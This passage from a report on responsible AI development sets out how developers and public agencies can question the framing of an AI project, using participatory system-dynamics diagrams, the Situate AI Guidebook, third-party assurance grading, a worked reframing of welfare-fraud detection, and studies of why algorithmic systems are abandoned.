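Developers have the best chance of changing a framing before there is a prototype to defend. They could proceed in four steps:

1. *Write down the framing and some alternatives.* The note should state the goal, the target variable, whom the system acts on, what happens to the people it flags, and who bears each kind of error. At least one alternative should do without AI. The City of San Francisco, in its *SF AI Playbook*, asks staff to keep the problem statement neutral and to confirm that the problem needs AI at all. "Catch welfare cheats" is not neutral, because it already names a culprit. "The city pays some households the wrong amount" leaves the cause and the remedy open. The OECD, in its *AI in Government Suitability Canvas*, also has teams compare AI with simpler options, but only after they have defined the problem.
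2. *Establish who authorised it.* The developer asks who made each important choice, when, and under what power. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, recommends terms of reference that set out the scope, authority and limits of a deliberation. An AI project could keep a similar page. If the only explanation for the target is "the vendor's default", no entitled person has chosen it.
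3. *Hear the decision subjects while "do not build" is still a possible answer.* This has to happen before the client signs a contract that is expensive to cancel. A community advocate told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies tend to postpone consultation until "the tool is already created". Other advice from advocates was to pay people for their time and tell them what came of their comments. *Deciding how to respond* also recommends a log of arguments and counter-arguments, in which an objection to the premise would have its own entry. Someone with the power to stop the project should answer that entry in writing. If nobody is willing to consider stopping, the developer should tell the participants so before they give up an evening.
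4. *Choose a response.* The developer can propose a different framing, return the question to a body with authority, build the system under conditions, or decline.

The right response depends on what is wrong with the framing.

| What is wrong | Response | Why a different response would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The aim is wrongful | Decline | Better accuracy would help the client do wrong |
| Nobody can measure the target | Reframe, or decline if no measurable target serves the purpose | A public vote can't create the missing data |
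| The target is a poor proxy for an agreed goal | Reframe by changing the target | Declining would give up a benefit that everyone wants |
| Nobody with authority chose the framing | Return the question to a body with authority | A better model would still lack authorisation |
| An entitled body chose it, but people dispute the design | Build under conditions | Declining would leave the design to someone else |
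| An entitled body chose it, but people object to the premise | Return the objection to that body, then build under conditions or decline | A new threshold would not answer the objection |

A framing can have several of these defects. It makes sense to check for a wrongful aim first, because a developer who finds one does not need to know whether the data are good enough. In the visa-vetting case, a measurable substitute for "contribution to society" would not have answered the rights groups' objections to the aim.

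The last row is the hardest case. If an elected council has heard claimants argue that it should not score poor households, answered them and still voted for the model, a developer may build it without usurping anyone's authority. A developer who agrees with the claimants may also decline. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people are not obliged to legitimate a system just because they can, and that abolishing it will often be more appropriate.

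Conditions have little effect unless they bind the client after the developer has left. For a fraud model, the contract could set a maximum number of wrongly flagged people and require both human review of each case and an independent test after six months. It should also specify who must switch the model off if it fails the test. A promise to "monitor fairness" is too vague because it doesn't specify when the client must stop using the model.

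An employee who refuses the work alone is easy to replace. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of ethics toolkits for AI developers, recommends that toolkits help staff make their case to management and treat ethical work as collective action. Ten engineers who sign the same memo are harder to ignore than one, and each takes less risk.

### Drawing the problem with the people who live with it

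Several research groups have designed tools for parts of this procedure. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing what a model should do through community-based system dynamics, a method in which people draw what they think causes a problem.

Participants begin by naming things that can rise or fall, and draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. They mark the arrow with a plus if the two move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. In the paper's lending example, a group's average credit score rises with payments made, so that arrow gets a plus, and falls with loan defaults, so that arrow gets a minus. A higher score brings the group more loans, and therefore more borrowers.

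Participants then look for loops, which are chains of arrows that return to their starting point. More borrowers make more payments, which raise the average score and lead to more loans. Every arrow in this loop has a plus, so the loop amplifies any initial rise or fall. More borrowers also mean more defaults, which lower the score and reduce lending. This loop contains one minus, so it counteracts the initial change.

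A more exact version, the stock-and-flow diagram, shows how quantities grow and shrink over time. Suppose a district has 1,000 borrowers. In one year, 200 people receive loans, 150 finish repaying and 100 default, which leaves 950. If the defaults lower the average score, lenders might make only 150 new loans the next year. With the same number of repayments and defaults, 850 borrowers would remain. A computer can repeat this calculation over many years and show what would happen if lenders changed their rules.

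The diagram also shows what its makers have left out. In the lending example, people who default leave the model and have no further effect on it. Someone who has defaulted might object that the debt affected their whole family's credit, and ask for an arrow showing that effect.

Martin and colleagues apply the same thinking to the hospital risk score. Its designers assumed that sicker patients had spent more on care and that nothing else affected spending. Ruth, the invented patient who loses a day's wages with every appointment, could have added an arrow from lost wages to cancelled visits, and another from cancelled visits to lower spending. The paper's claim that involving Black patients would probably have prevented the mistake is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The hospital would still have needed data to measure how strong the effects Ruth described were.

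Communities have used the method in public health, ecology and social work, including a mental-health project in Afghanistan. Martin and colleagues do not report testing it on a machine-learning project. They want communities to learn to use the method themselves, so that participants do more than supply information. Even then, a client can approve of the finished diagram without changing its original target.

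### Questions for an agency's own staff

The Situate AI Guidebook is a set of 132 questions for public agencies deciding whether to develop an AI tool. Kawakami and colleagues designed it between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people, mostly from four American agencies and three community groups, along with some social-work students. There are 52 questions about goals and intended use, 38 about social and legal matters, 18 about data and modelling, and 24 about how the agency will run the tool. In one, staff imagine that the tool perfectly improves the outcome it targets and say what new problems this might cause elsewhere. An agency considering a fraud detector might realise that it could not investigate all the cases a perfect one would find.

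A facilitator chooses the topics and the people to invite. The group discusses selected questions, and the facilitator records disagreements and missing information. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any further work needed, and the main counter-arguments with a reply to each. The agency publishes the report and invites comments. The researchers originally wanted participants to agree on a recommendation, but dropped this requirement because agency staff thought it impractical.

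The guidebook suits the first step of the procedure because it makes staff discuss the goal before anyone builds a model. It suits the third less well because the researchers designed it for discussions among an agency's own workers, and the general public comments only after those workers have made a recommendation. Some frontline workers feared speaking up in front of managers and suggested meeting among themselves first, and claimants would have even more reason to want their own meeting.

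Kawakami and colleagues checked the guidebook's questions and process with participants while developing it, but had not yet studied an agency using it to make a decision. The agencies planned to try it.

### Grading the choice of problem

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts examine AI projects much as accountants examine a company's books. The experts interview everyone from managers to the people affected, collect documents and code, and grade each stage of the project as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For each criterion, they grade both how the team worked and the results.

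Two of the criteria bear directly on framing. The first is how thoroughly a team has considered alternatives. A team is lagging if it has considered neither the existing method nor any simpler option without AI. It reaches the basic grade by using the existing method as a baseline, and the intermediate grade by also looking briefly at some simple non-AI options. The top grade requires exploring enough non-AI options in depth.

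The other criterion is how the team turns a practical problem into a technical one. A lagging team has not deliberately considered different ways of doing this. A basic team has considered a few superficially, and an intermediate team has considered enough of them in some depth. An industry-leading team has also done preliminary work on the consequences of each before choosing. CarCorp's team would probably have earned a basic grade, because it went through several targets without asking what each would mean for people looking for a loan.

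Separate criteria cover the system's purpose and whether the team listened to the people concerned, but none covers who was entitled to set the goal. A vendor could therefore get top marks for a carefully researched target that no public body had approved. An assessor using the criteria would have to add that question.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a private company's retired tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used these systems, but nobody who needed housing. They did not collect the data or performance results, so they tested the interviews more thoroughly than the grading of results.

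The interviews did reveal problems with framing. A manager said the company had built the document tool because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI. A designer called the tool "something that no one was asking for". Most of the six outside experts interviewed thought the framework was sound, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. PwC, which helped fund the research, is an accounting firm that sells assurance services, so it has an interest in the idea catching on.

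### From suspected cheats to unclaimed benefits

Hans de Zwart suggested that Amsterdam look for people who don't claim the benefits they are entitled to, instead of looking for fraud. The invented city from the beginning of this report shows what this change would involve. The city's fraud model picked 1,000 of 20,000 households for inspection and found 200 of the 400 that were cheating.

Now suppose another 30,000 low-income households receive no benefits, and 3,000 of them are entitled to some. A new model picks 1,000 of the 30,000 for a letter offering help with a claim, and 400 of those households turn out to be entitled.

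| | Find applicants who may be cheating | Find people who do not claim what they are owed |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An inspection that ends in a repayment order | A household that is entitled to money it does not receive |
| Data | Past inspections, mostly of people the city already suspected | Income, rent and family records, mostly of people outside the benefits system |
| Wrongly selected | 800 honest households, which face an inspection | 600 households, which get an offer they can't use |
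| Missed | 200 cheating households, at the taxpayer's expense | 2,600 entitled households, which go without the money |

Eighty percent of the fraud model's selections are wrong, compared with 60 percent of the new model's, but it matters more that a needless letter does far less harm than a needless inspection. The city could therefore send many more letters and miss fewer people. The most serious errors in the new version are the misses, which still fall on the poor but leave them no worse off than before the city built the model.

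The new target is also easier to define, because the law specifies who is entitled to benefits. If the city has reliable figures for income, rent and family size, it can calculate entitlement from the rules, without a predictive model. If some of these figures are missing, a model might help, but past applications would be a poor guide to people who never apply. The city could collect better data by sending offers to a random sample and recording who turns out to be eligible. This is easier to justify than inspecting a random sample of claimants for fraud.

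The new version still has problems. The city would have to examine records of people who never asked it for anything, and some of them would object. Someone might spend a day on an application and be refused. If officials paid the wrong person, that person could end up in debt. The city would also hold a new list of poor households. Its fraud investigators might want to use the list, so the council should forbid that use before anyone compiles it.

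Claimants might also explain why people don't apply for benefits. In a system-dynamics workshop, a claimant could draw an arrow marked plus from inspections to fear of the benefits office, and an arrow marked minus from that fear to new claims. If they are right, the fraud model discourages people who have done nothing wrong from applying, a harm that doesn't appear in the first column of the table.

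The new framing does not give the budget office what it asked for. If each of the 400 households gains €1,500 a year, the city spends an extra €600,000, and everyone claiming fraudulently keeps their money. Some councillors will reasonably say that fraud weakens public support for benefits and that the city has to deal with it. The developer should therefore present both versions to the council, with their costs and errors, and let it choose one, both or neither.

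### Why projects stop in practice

People subject to an AI system's decisions, and their allies, usually have to campaign from outside the organisation responsible for it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. In 24 cases, the organisation responsible or a public authority had abandoned the system in at least one place. The campaigns typically began when someone discovered a system or its harms. Critics then gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owners, who decided whether to repair the system, abandon it or do nothing.

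Outsiders can take a long time to learn that a system exists, and gathering evidence about its effects is hard for them. Pittsburgh used a predictive policing system for more than a year before the public learned of it. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers had to ask home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect those patients. A developer knows about the system from the beginning and can often run such a test in an afternoon.

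Most of the abandoned systems ended because an organisation that developed or used them chose to stop. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department decided to halt a four-year pilot for predicting child maltreatment. Courts took much longer. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over cuts to home care. Most owners that abandoned a system did not reconsider the decisions it had influenced. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but hundreds of others got nothing.

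Johnson and colleagues relied on public sources, which rarely cover projects that end before launch. Chappidi and Singh tried to include such projects by combining two sets of cases. They found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents, which then had 2,109 entries. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that went ahead but that the respondents thought should have been abandoned.

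Of the 91 public cases, 77 ended after deployment. Many of the practitioners' projects ran into trouble earlier, and for different reasons. The table counts every contributing reason, so a case can appear more than once. Where the paper gives two different counts, the table shows both.

| Reason | Public cases (of 91) | Practitioners' projects (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
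| Feedback or protest from people with a stake | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Problems during development | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational reasons | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time, computing power or skills | 4 | 9 |

The two columns don't show how common each reason is among AI projects in general. People report systems to an incident database because the systems caused harm or controversy, so ethical concerns are bound to appear often. The survey is small, its respondents came through professional networks, and 5 of the 17 projects never stopped. But the survey suggests that many projects end quietly because the data are poor or the money runs out. Most respondents described no formal process for deciding whether to build a system, and Chappidi and Singh found that very few responsible-AI tools include "do not build" as an acceptable answer.

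A developer who wants to stop a harmful project may persuade managers more easily by talking about missing data or maintenance costs. This is fair if the problems are real. Stanford University, for example, withdrew a language model called Alpaca that critics said spread misinformation, and its spokesperson cited only the cost of maintaining it. But practical arguments stop working once someone finds the money or the data, so a developer who also has an ethical objection should put it on record.

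Stopped systems often return. Chappidi and Singh had to exclude many incidents from their count because the owner had only paused, moved or altered the system. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video-surveillance programme and appointed a new board to oversee it years later. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest. Many practitioners also expected their organisations to revisit abandoned projects, for example when they had "more time". Three said that outsourcing the work had proved cheaper or easier.

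Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down what would have to change before they revive a project. Those conditions should follow from the reason for stopping. If a council drops a system that scores claimants' honesty because nobody can measure honesty, a larger budget is no reason to try again. If it drops a fraud model because no elected body approved the target, the developers can revive it once the council has voted for the target.
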